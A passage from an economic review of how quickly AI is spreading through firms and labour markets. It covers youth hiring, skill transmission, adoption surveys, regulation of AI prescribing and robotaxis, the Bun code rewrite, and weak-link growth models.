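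This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not harm people who already had jobs. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when firms use far more capable agents. The Danish and American results can both be right if AI has not harmed existing workers but has led employers to hire fewer beginners. The results could also differ because the two countries' labour markets differ, or because something other than AI explains much of the American gap.

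Other recent indicators are mixed. Catrinescu reports that American advertisements for entry-level jobs were 7.5 percent lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while those for senior jobs were 14.7 percent higher. People with more than ten years' experience made up 30 percent of applicants for entry-level jobs, the largest group. But by spring 2026 employers planned to hire 5.6 percent more new graduates than the year before, after planning a small cut the previous autumn. The OECD thinks AI has played a limited role in young people's difficulties.

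The evidence that AI has affected the hiring of young Americans is fairly good, mainly because of the pattern by age and by type of AI use. The size of the effect is uncertain, and an estimate of about 9 percentage points is as defensible as one of 18.

### How experts pass on their skills

Young people do useful work beside experts and learn by doing it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models what happens to growth when machines take over that work.

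People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert who produces anything hires several novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do. A novice who works with an expert acquires that expert's tacit knowledge (practical skill that nobody can fully write down) and becomes equally skilled in the next period. Novices compete to work with the best experts, and the least skilled experts can't afford to hire anyone. The economy grows because the best experts each pass their knowledge on to several novices.

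Suppose ten outstanding lawyers, with a skill of 200, train five novices each, while ordinary lawyers, with a skill of 100, train another fifty. The next generation has an average skill of 150. If AI takes over some of the junior work, the outstanding lawyers might need only three novices each. The other twenty train under ordinary lawyers instead, so everyone still has a job, but the next generation's average skill falls to 130.

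Output rises when firms first adopt the machines, because machines do the routine tasks better and the novices they release let more experts work. Growth then slows, as in Ide's model the best methods spread to fewer people in each generation. In a simplified version where every working expert trains n novices, and skill follows a Pareto distribution (one with a long upper tail) with exponent ζ, skill grows each generation by a factor of

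n^(1/ζ).

If ζ is 3 and a generation lasts 30 years, reducing n from 4 to 3 lowers annual growth from about 1.5 to 1.2 percent. After one generation, output is about 9 percent lower than it would have been with n at 4. That loss could exceed the initial gain from a modest technology, but not the gain from one that doubles output.

In the model, novices can't borrow against future earnings to pay to keep a place with a leading expert, because a lender can't seize knowledge if the borrower fails to repay. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. Experts therefore take on fewer novices than would be best for society, and automation can reduce the total income of present and future generations.

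But AI may also save experts time. If the ten leading lawyers can each supervise two cases instead of one, with three novices on each case, they train sixty novices, more than before. Average skill in the next generation then rises to 160. Ide thinks current evidence fits a loss of junior positions better than this expansion, though he acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the affected young people go or whom they learn from. New tasks that need many juniors would also speed up the spread of skills.

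The ADP data show a fall in junior employment, but in the model growth can slow without one. The model also assumes that human experts will always be essential. If AI learned their tacit knowledge and could apply it directly, firms would no longer need people to pass it on to the next generation.

### What a closed entrance would do to turnover

During the shift to computing, young Americans moved into the growing occupations, while most older workers did not. With AI, established workers have so far stayed in exposed occupations, while young people have trouble entering them. Economists could interpret this as normal generational change or as a breakdown of it.

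On the more hopeful reading, young people are going where employers need them. The exposed occupations supplied 57 percent of 22- to 25-year-olds' jobs in November 2022, and job losses there have since reduced the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in less exposed occupations offset roughly two-thirds of that loss. Young people who would earlier have become telephone operators made a similar move into offices and restaurants. Established workers, who would find retraining hardest, can stay until they retire.

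This works only if automation is slow enough. If careers last forty years, an occupation that hires nobody takes about twenty years to shrink by half through retirement alone. If AI can do half the work within five years, employers will face strong pressure to lay people off as well. Beginners also need other employers to have vacancies, and so far new jobs have not fully replaced those lost.

On the less hopeful reading, the exposed occupations will still need experienced people, but AI is cutting the junior jobs in which people gain that experience. The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession takes in 19 percent fewer beginners for ten years, and nobody fills the gap by joining mid-career. At the end of the decade, its workforce is less than 5 percent smaller, which employers might hardly notice. Twenty years later, it has 19 percent fewer people with 20 to 30 years'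 experience. In the computing wave, growth was delayed until young people with new skills started work. In this case, growth would accelerate early, as firms saved on junior staff, and slow down when too few people could replace the retiring experts.

Catrinescu models a firm in which both readings come true at different times. AI first reduces the need for juniors, which is lowest in 2027 in every version of the model that has a low point. As AI then takes over more of what seniors know, juniors who use it can do that work at a third of the cost, and their share of the staff rises from 58 to 66 percent by 2035. But they get less practice on work that AI can't do, so fewer become experts. In the main version, the firm loses no output until 2032, but the loss reaches 9 percent of its work by 2050. These dates depend on an adoption curve that Catrinescu chose and on how fast AI absorbs experts'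 judgement, which nobody has measured.

The less hopeful reading would be more convincing if pay for experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI were rising quickly because employers expected a shortage. The ADP data show little sign of this, although employers may not plan that far ahead. If AI can do the experts' work before today's mid-career staff retire, the people who weren't hired as beginners will lose income, but output need not suffer. If it can't, firms will be short of workers with twenty years' experience because they hired fewer beginners in the 2020s.

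## Whether firms and institutions are adopting AI faster than earlier technologies

AI can displace workers, or leave employers short of experts, only as fast as employers adopt it. American workers have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. But most use it for a small part of their work, and few firms seem to have reorganised around it.

### How long earlier technologies took

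*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the 2010 version of the paper. Railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while PCs took less than 15 years.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from how its use grew afterwards, since use rises steeply at first and more gently later. America's fleet of steam and motor ships was already growing gently early in the records, so they date adoption there to about 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Japan's fleet grew much more steeply, so they date adoption there to 1901. This kind of lag ends when a country starts using a technology, and most people or firms there may adopt it much later.

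The lags have been shrinking for two centuries. A technology invented ten years after another reached countries 4.3 years sooner on average, and the trend was almost as strong before 1950 as after it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. Some of their estimates are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, years |
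|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Recent inventions don't always spread quickly. Solar power and electric cars took far longer to spread than digital technologies of similar age. The very short lag for 4G may understate how long adoption took, because it counts everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

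In rich countries, according to Fink and colleagues, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption roughly halves for every century between inventions. Extending their trend to 2022 gives a lag of about ten years. AI's lag is much shorter than that if counted from ChatGPT, but not if counted from the first neural networks in the 1950s. The starting date matters for the comparison because Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype that few people ever drove, not from a widely used product like ChatGPT.

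They also find that early arrival doesn't guarantee heavy use. Developing countries use the average technology about 53 percent as intensively as rich ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones reached poor countries with shorter delays, but the gap in intensity of use between rich and poor countries widened.

### Why estimates of AI use run from 18 to 78 percent

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from late 2025. One found that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, and another found that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The third, a survey of senior executives, implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to TechInformed.

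All three figures could be right. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 110. If only the largest uses AI, 10 percent of firms have adopted it, but 55 percent of workers have an employer that uses it, and perhaps only a few of those workers use it themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by employment. Executives may also count minor uses that a small-business owner would leave out, or overstate their company's use of AI to make it look modern.

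The wording of the question matters just as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out a baker who used it only to write advertisements. It then began asking about use in any business function. This change caused most of the rise in the reported rate of AI use, which according to EIG, a research group, was 10 percent in September under the old wording and 17.3 percent in November under the new one.

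Later surveys with the same wording show the trend better. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, tracks the Census figures, which rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates that the average of six surveys reached 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. The Bureau has since had to ask about "Super Intelligence", the government's new name for AI. The first two surveys after that change gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

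If every firm eventually adopts AI, the rise since November 2025 implies a speed of about 0.5 in the logistic equation from the first section. Answers to the old question imply almost the same speed, with 3.7 percent of firms using AI in September 2023 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*) and 10 percent two years later. At 0.5, going from 10 to 90 percent of firms takes about nine years, which is between the 4.4 and 14.6 years that Levy Yeyati studied. If only half of all firms ever adopt AI, the speed is about 0.7, and going from 10 to 90 percent of those eventual adopters takes about six years.

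However, Levy Yeyati's curve tracks the automation of work, while the Census Bureau counts any firm that used AI at least once in the past two weeks. Only about one firm in ten answers the Bureau's survey, and firms with something to say about AI may be more likely to reply.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Among workers, 24 percent had used it for their jobs in the previous week. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) draws on that work and says the internet took about five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two. Most American homes didn't have a computer until about 20 years after the first mass-market PC went on sale in 1981.

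A PC was expensive, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people can get AI faster than they could get earlier technologies, but weaker evidence that they will change their work faster. User growth has also slowed since the first rush. According to Poleg's account of the survey, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from roughly three in ten in late 2024 to nearly four in ten in the second quarter of 2026.

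### From a chatbot licence to reorganised work

A law firm that buys every lawyer a chatbot licence has given them access to AI. If some of them use it to draft letters, the firm uses AI on a few tasks. To reorganise around AI, it might have an AI system review every contract, pass only the unusual ones to a lawyer, and charge clients by the contract instead of by the hour.

Surveys of how much workers use AI suggest that most adopters still use it only in limited ways. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, and for more than 40 percent of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate of at least half. Gallup polling summarised in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* found that half of American workers use AI but only 13 percent use it daily.

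Bonney and colleagues asked firms about their use of AI in 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and human resources. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, and 71 percent of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. Some workers used AI at firms that had not formally adopted it, and some firms had adopted it but their workers didn't use it for their own tasks.

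About 2 percent of firms said AI had reduced their employment, and Tabarrok notes that slightly more said it had increased it. Reductions were more common in firms that used AI in many functions and had invested in changing their operations. Once Bonney and colleagues allowed for these differences, workers' own use of AI had no significant link to job cuts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that employers cut jobs when they reorganise rather than when their staff start using chatbots. If so, the few job losses so far are a poor guide to what will happen when more firms reorganise.

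At least some organisations are using AI more heavily. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. Its output, measured in tokens (short pieces of text), grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output for organisations that were already customers in June 2025 grew nearly fourfold, which accounted for about half of the total increase. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones.

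The study comes from OpenAI, and longer answers would increase the count even if they were no more useful. Time savings have grown much more slowly. Generative AI saved American workers 1.6 percent of all working hours in early 2025 and 2.2 percent in early 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

Firms' own records may be part of the difficulty. Appel and colleagues studied businesses that connect Anthropic's model Claude directly to their software. These businesses seemed to care less about price than about what the model could do. For complex work, however, the model needed the right background information, and some firms may have to spend heavily on modernising their data to supply it. A hospital with patient records in five incompatible systems would face this problem however good the model became, unless AI could also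 merge the records.

European firms can buy largely the same AI products as American firms, but *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that American workers and firms use AI considerably more. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms explain an important part of this gap. Adoption is also closely related to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations affect how fast AI spreads, although well-managed firms may also have more work that suits AI.

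Europe's slower adoption of AI could leave its productivity further behind that of the United States. Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour rose 88 percent in the United States and 30 percent in the euro countries. Bick and colleagues cite earlier research that links this difference to America's faster and more effective use of computers and software.

### Faster tasks, modest output

AI speeds up many individual tasks. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 percent in experiments at real workplaces. Gains are generally lower still in studies of ordinary adoption outside experiments. More than 70 percent of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, so they probably overstate how much AI improves productivity across a whole job.

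In software development, a large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in what reaches customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the effort behind a software release, and deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing take the rest. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast but do everything else at the old speed, each release takes 77 percent of the original time (0.36/2.8 + 0.64), and releases rise by 30 percent. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56 percent unless AI also sped up the other work. This example is an illustration, not Demirer and colleagues' explanation.

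Releases are an imperfect measure of output too. A release may contain more improvements than it used to, and much software never leaves the company that wrote it. But if developers were producing much more software that people wanted, downloads should have risen further once users had time to find it.

Firms may become less productive at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the productivity J-curve in American factories, using Census surveys covering 2017 and 2021. Factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had total factor productivity about 1.3 percent lower, after allowing for many other differences. A second method, meant to isolate AI's effect, gave a loss of roughly 44 percent. That estimate applies only to factories whose decision to adopt depended on having enough AI expertise, and McElheran and colleagues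 don't consider it typical.

Some of the loss was real, rather than a result of statisticians missing investment. Factories that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older factories lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as regular performance reviews. For example, a factory that uses an algorithm to schedule production may stop holding the meetings where workers pointed out problems, and realize only later that it needed them.

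The recovery is harder to measure. Among younger factories, those with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2 percent more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021, but this result covers only factories that survived. McElheran and colleagues also don't know exactly when each factory adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts. These factories used machine vision and forecasting software, not the language models and agents that firms use now. Rebuilding a production line around AI agents could cause a similar dip, but drafting emails with a chatbot should cause a much smaller one.

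Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years. This is about half a percentage point a year, close to Cowen's guess of how much AI will add to growth.

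National statistics don't show a clear boom either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that American output per hour outside farming grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years. Output per hour rose 88 percent between 1995 and 2025, which is also about 2.1 percent a year.

An AI contribution as small as workers report would be easy to miss in these figures. The hours saved by AI grew by about half a percent of total working time in the year to early 2026. If workers spent all of that time on equally useful work, and capital stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about 0.3 percent. Output per hour can also rise for reasons that have little to do with better use of AI, such as companies installing more equipment per worker, or hiring fewer beginners, which raises the average experience of their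 workers.

Bick and colleagues find that in both Europe and the United States, industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth. Industries such as software and finance may adopt new technology sooner because they were already improving quickly.

### What regulators and schools have allowed

Health care businesses are slightly more likely to use AI than businesses overall, even though health care is a standard example of an industry that adopts technology slowly. Kent Applied reports that 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. A clinic can use AI to answer emails or write up notes without asking a regulator, but how quickly it can let AI prescribe drugs depends on what the authorities permit.

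Utah is letting AI prescribe medicines in stages. In October 2026 it let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients in advance and review those for the next 400 afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

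At 50 patients a week, Nolla would need prior approval for two weeks and full review for another eight, so the rule would delay the savings in doctors' time by ten weeks. That is far shorter than the decades in Comin and Hobijn's data, but the rule covers only one mild condition in one state. It would noticeably affect growth only if regulators extended such permissions to more serious conditions and other states copied them, and nobody knows how long that would take.

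Regulators can also restrict permission they have already given, as California did with driverless cars. In November 2026, when Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, the state barred them from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it then stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars could still use city streets.

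In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A regulator who looked only at that average might have left the cars on the freeway, but every car in a fleet may share the same software fault. A mistake that would make one human driver lose a licence can therefore take thousands of driverless cars off the road at once. This makes an AI's permission to operate less secure than a person's, even when the AI is safer on average.

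In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Education Week, 2026). Millions of young people had already started using chatbots by then, so widespread use doesn't guarantee that institutions will accept a technology. The bans will have little effect on output in the next few years because pupils aren't yet in the workforce, but they could affect it later if they leave future workers with better or worse skills.

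In all three cases, officials restricted only particular uses of AI, limiting what a system could prescribe, which roads a car could use and which pupils could use a chatbot. A forecaster who assumes that regulation slows all AI equally will therefore overestimate the delay for office work and may underestimate it for medicine and transport.

### How the two sides read the same figures

People who expect a rapid transformation can point out that AI has already reached users, the stage that took earlier technologies longest. Use is also deepening. ChatGPT Enterprise's output for existing customers grew nearly fourfold in nine months. Their view doesn't require large gains in national statistics yet, because in their models most of the growth comes after AI has automated the great majority of tasks.

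Narayanan and Kapoor's side can reply that firms take longer to reorganise around AI than to get access to it. If AI saves 2.2 percent of working hours after three and a half years, most of that reorganisation is still to come. Models of rapid transformation, in which use soon follows capability, are also hard to reconcile with these figures, unless today's AI is much less useful in practice than it looks in tests. Some of today's AI surely is less useful, and the surveys can't separate tasks that AI does badly from tasks that firms haven't yet given it.

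Software is probably the hardest case for both sides to explain. Programmers adopted AI early and need no licence to use it, yet the number of releases grew far less than the amount of code they wrote. The 30 percent gain in releases is still much larger than any gain in the national figures, and other firms use software to automate their own work.

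## Whether AI can avoid depending on people who adjust slowly

Displaced accountants who can't become electricians hold back growth only if the economy needs more electricians and no machine can do the work. Managers who won't reorganise an insurance company matter less if a new insurer can take its customers. People who expect a rapid transformation can therefore accept that workers and firms adjust slowly and still argue that AI will bypass them. Economists who study weak links reply that production may need people for some tasks for a long time, which would keep growth slow even if everybody adjusted immediately.

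### Ways around slow workers and slow firms

A developer that has trained an AI model to prepare tax returns can run a thousand copies of it the same day, given enough chips, while a college that wants to add a thousand electricians to the workforce has to teach each one. Running more copies doesn't require more training places or depend on whether workers are too close to retirement to learn something new. When a better model comes out, customers can switch to it without waiting for a generation of workers to leave.

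Someone still has to fit the model into each customer's business, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect delay at this step. Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, list its speed as one of three questions that divide forecasters. Those who expect rapid diffusion think that highly capable AI could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that slow its own deployment. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that AI, unlike electricity and steam, might also do the compliance work and speed up regulatory approval.

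Those who expect slow diffusion answer that approval, liability, construction and public opposition cause delays however capable the AI is. Sarma and colleagues doubt that today's figures can settle the argument, because the case for rapid diffusion is about systems far more capable than today's. They also cite a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. Current tools are much better, but an AI that managed its own introduction would still have to be better than those programmers at judging where it was useful.

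If established firms won't change, new firms staffed mainly by AI could replace them. Suppose an AI-run insurer starts with 1 percent of a market that isn't growing. It would reach half the market in nearly ten years if its sales rose 50 percent a year, and in less than six if they doubled every year. Staff at the old insurers wouldn't have to retrain. But the new insurer needs a licence, capital and customers who trust it, so even this route takes years.

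AI companies could also automate their own research first, as the models of research feedback assume. Sarma and colleagues point out that capabilities might then advance very quickly inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy looked ordinary. However, research has weak links too. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress slows if the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, because those tasks come to dominate the cost of research. Besides making AI more capable, developers also have to keep making it cheaper to run, which increases the number of AI researchers much as population growth increases the number of human ones.

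### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

The best evidence for the bypass argument so far comes from software. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Anthropic's model Claude to move its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year, during which it couldn't have fixed bugs or added features, according to *The Rustification of Bun*. With Claude the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices.

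Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that they translated the whole program in about two days, with two hostile reviews of every change. The result didn't compile into a working program at first, so Claude spent about another 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Willison (2026) later found the names of Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude software and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

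Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a version of Claude that the public couldn't yet buy, so he had an interest in the project succeeding and better tools than most firms. Still, the program works, and the project took about a thirtieth of the time that people were estimated to need.

Software of this kind suits AI unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, the compiler caught many mistakes within seconds, and a failed attempt wasted only computing time. Bun's team needed nobody's permission, and its users could keep using the same commands. An insurer that wants to rebuild its claims department has no such specification, and some of its mistakes would affect people whose houses had burned down. Although the Bun rewrite is strong evidence that AI can replace a year of engineering, it is weak evidence that AI can reorganise a hospital, because nobody outside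 Bun's team had to change how they worked.

### What free software would be worth

Suppose AI went further and made all software free and unlimited. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, the economy would hardly notice. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.3, lower than in the surveying firm, so each task limits the others more tightly. If AI makes a group of tasks free, and those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

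(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods (σ) is 0.5, making software free would raise GDP by 2 percent, equal to its share. If σ is 0.3, the gain would be less than 1 percent. The gains are small because people would still need the same houses, meals and operations.

This calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, so it assumes that the programmers AI replaces do no other work. If the freed people and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). The table shows both cases for σ = 0.3.

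| Work that AI does for free | Share of all costs, percent | Output if freed resources stay idle | Output if they move to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 | 0.9 percent higher | 2.9 percent higher |
| Cognitive work, taken as half of labour income | 33 | 19 percent higher | 78 percent higher |
| Nearly everything | 95 | 3.6 times as high | 72 times as high |

Whether displaced workers find other jobs makes little difference to GDP if AI automates only software, but a very large difference if it automates all cognitive work. The more AI can do, the more the economy gains from moving people to the work it can't do, so weak links and labour frictions aren't simply rival explanations of slow growth.

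The results also depend on the elasticity σ. Jones and Tonetti support a low value with estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. These mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat them as an upper limit for σ. They also show that the share of income American businesses pay for computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since the late 1990s, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if σ is low, because abundant computing becomes cheap while scarce things keep their value. If σ were 0.75, free cognitive work would more than triple output even if all the freed resources stayed idle.

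### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to explain American growth since 1950. A firm in the model switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at the moment it switches. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people improve slowly. This gives

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' extra rate of improvement).

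The baseline combines people's own improvement with everything else that raises productivity. For private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline at −0.1 percent a year, capital's share at 0.35 and the extra improvement of machines at 3.6 percentage points. Together these give TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year. If businesses had kept improving their machines but had automated no new tasks after 1950, this growth would have been 87 percent lower.

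The weakest part of the accounting is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half as high, the estimated gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to almost nothing. An earlier version of their paper used a slightly different definition and put the gap at 5 points or more, and they warn that the current numbers may change too.

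### Two futures with weak links

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run this loop at two speeds.

If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year now to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. Growth after that depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite in the equations after about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk given in February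 2026. The two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so economists couldn't tell from growth figures in the coming decades which one the economy was on.

If machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe today's economy, but it still shows that weak links don't guarantee slow growth. In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the later growth figures, to 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case.

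Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is more optimistic than the slow case in this work suggests. He thinks it quite possible that AI will speed up growth, but expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His example of the delay is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 desert race for them. He still believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links could bring harm sooner than benefits, because someone using AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link to do great damage.

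### Slow growth without any friction

In both simulations, workers move to the remaining tasks at once, and machines take over a task as soon as they are cheaper than workers. Neither simulation includes delays from retraining, waiting for a job or regulation. Growth is slow in the historical case because machines take a long time to become good enough at the last tasks. If the American economy grows 2.3 percent a year in the 2030s, that alone won't show that institutions held AI back, since a model without institutions produces much the same figure.

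However, the model's historical pace comes from real businesses, which did face frictions. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to consider how many producers had automated a task, not whether a machine for it existed. A town where operators still connected calls in 1950 would count as not automated, although automatic switches had existed for decades. The model therefore treats any past delay by managers, unions or regulators as slow progress in machines. If those delays were large and AI can avoid them, the historical case is too slow.

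The size of the gain when firms switch to machines can help tell the two explanations apart. Without frictions, a firm adopts a machine as soon as it is barely worthwhile, so the immediate gain is small. If a rule or an old routine delays the firm until the machine costs half as much as a person, the immediate gain is large. Factory owners who raised output sharply by rearranging their machines around electric motors had probably been delayed in this way. Large immediate gains from AI would also suggest that something had delayed adoption, unless the AI had just improved suddenly.

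Conversable Economist notes that organisational and political change can be the weak link. This use of the term is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any cause of slow growth then counts as a weak link.

### Is the last human work essential?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that Jones and Tonetti's model is not specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve all machines according to a fixed pattern. Coey instead expects companies to aim their research at whichever tasks limit production, because that research is the most profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar process with data. When tasks limit one another, investment shifts towards the tasks for which machines have the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

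Coey also questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task. If AI helped each of the surveying firm's inspectors examine twice as many buildings, the limit on output would rise from 100 to 200, even though AI still couldn't inspect anything by itself. The firm might also inspect only the buildings whose photographs looked suspicious. Jones and Tonetti allow new methods for an existing task, such as using a tractor instead of an ox, but their list of tasks never changes. AT&T, by contrast, eliminated much of its operators' work by having callers dial for themselves.

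Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that companies can expand by investing. This would speed up growth in the model only if digital workers could do the weak-link tasks, and whether they can is the point in dispute. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. That is true of the limit that people impose, though a low elasticity would still make a shortage of energy costly. He also blames Jones's slow growth almost entirely on the elasticity and hardly at all on the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti's own rule of thumb suggests otherwise. They measure the strength of the loop between ideas and automation as roughly

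F = (p + x/(1 − σ))/g

where p is people's yearly improvement, x the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g the current growth of total output. Growth can explode if F is above one. With p at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7, g at 3 and σ at 0.3, F is almost exactly one. Raising σ to 0.5 lifts it to 1.3, while doubling the pace of automation lifts it to 1.8. An F of 2, as in the computer-industry case, still takes about four decades to produce an explosion.

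Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that carries what it learns from one task to another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He expects AI to raise TFP by less than 0.53 percent in total over ten years, because many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for a machine to learn from. Both forecasts depend on what AI will be able to do, so faster retraining would not show which is right.

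A more basic disagreement is over which human tasks growth needs. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires the task to grow too or become limitlessly valuable. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is a bottleneck. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck tasks, and people might keep other work without holding back growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues in response that some bottlenecks are physical. When computing power is limited, people stay in work if automating one of these tasks takes a very large amount of it. When computing power is unlimited, people remain necessary only if no amount of it can automate the task.

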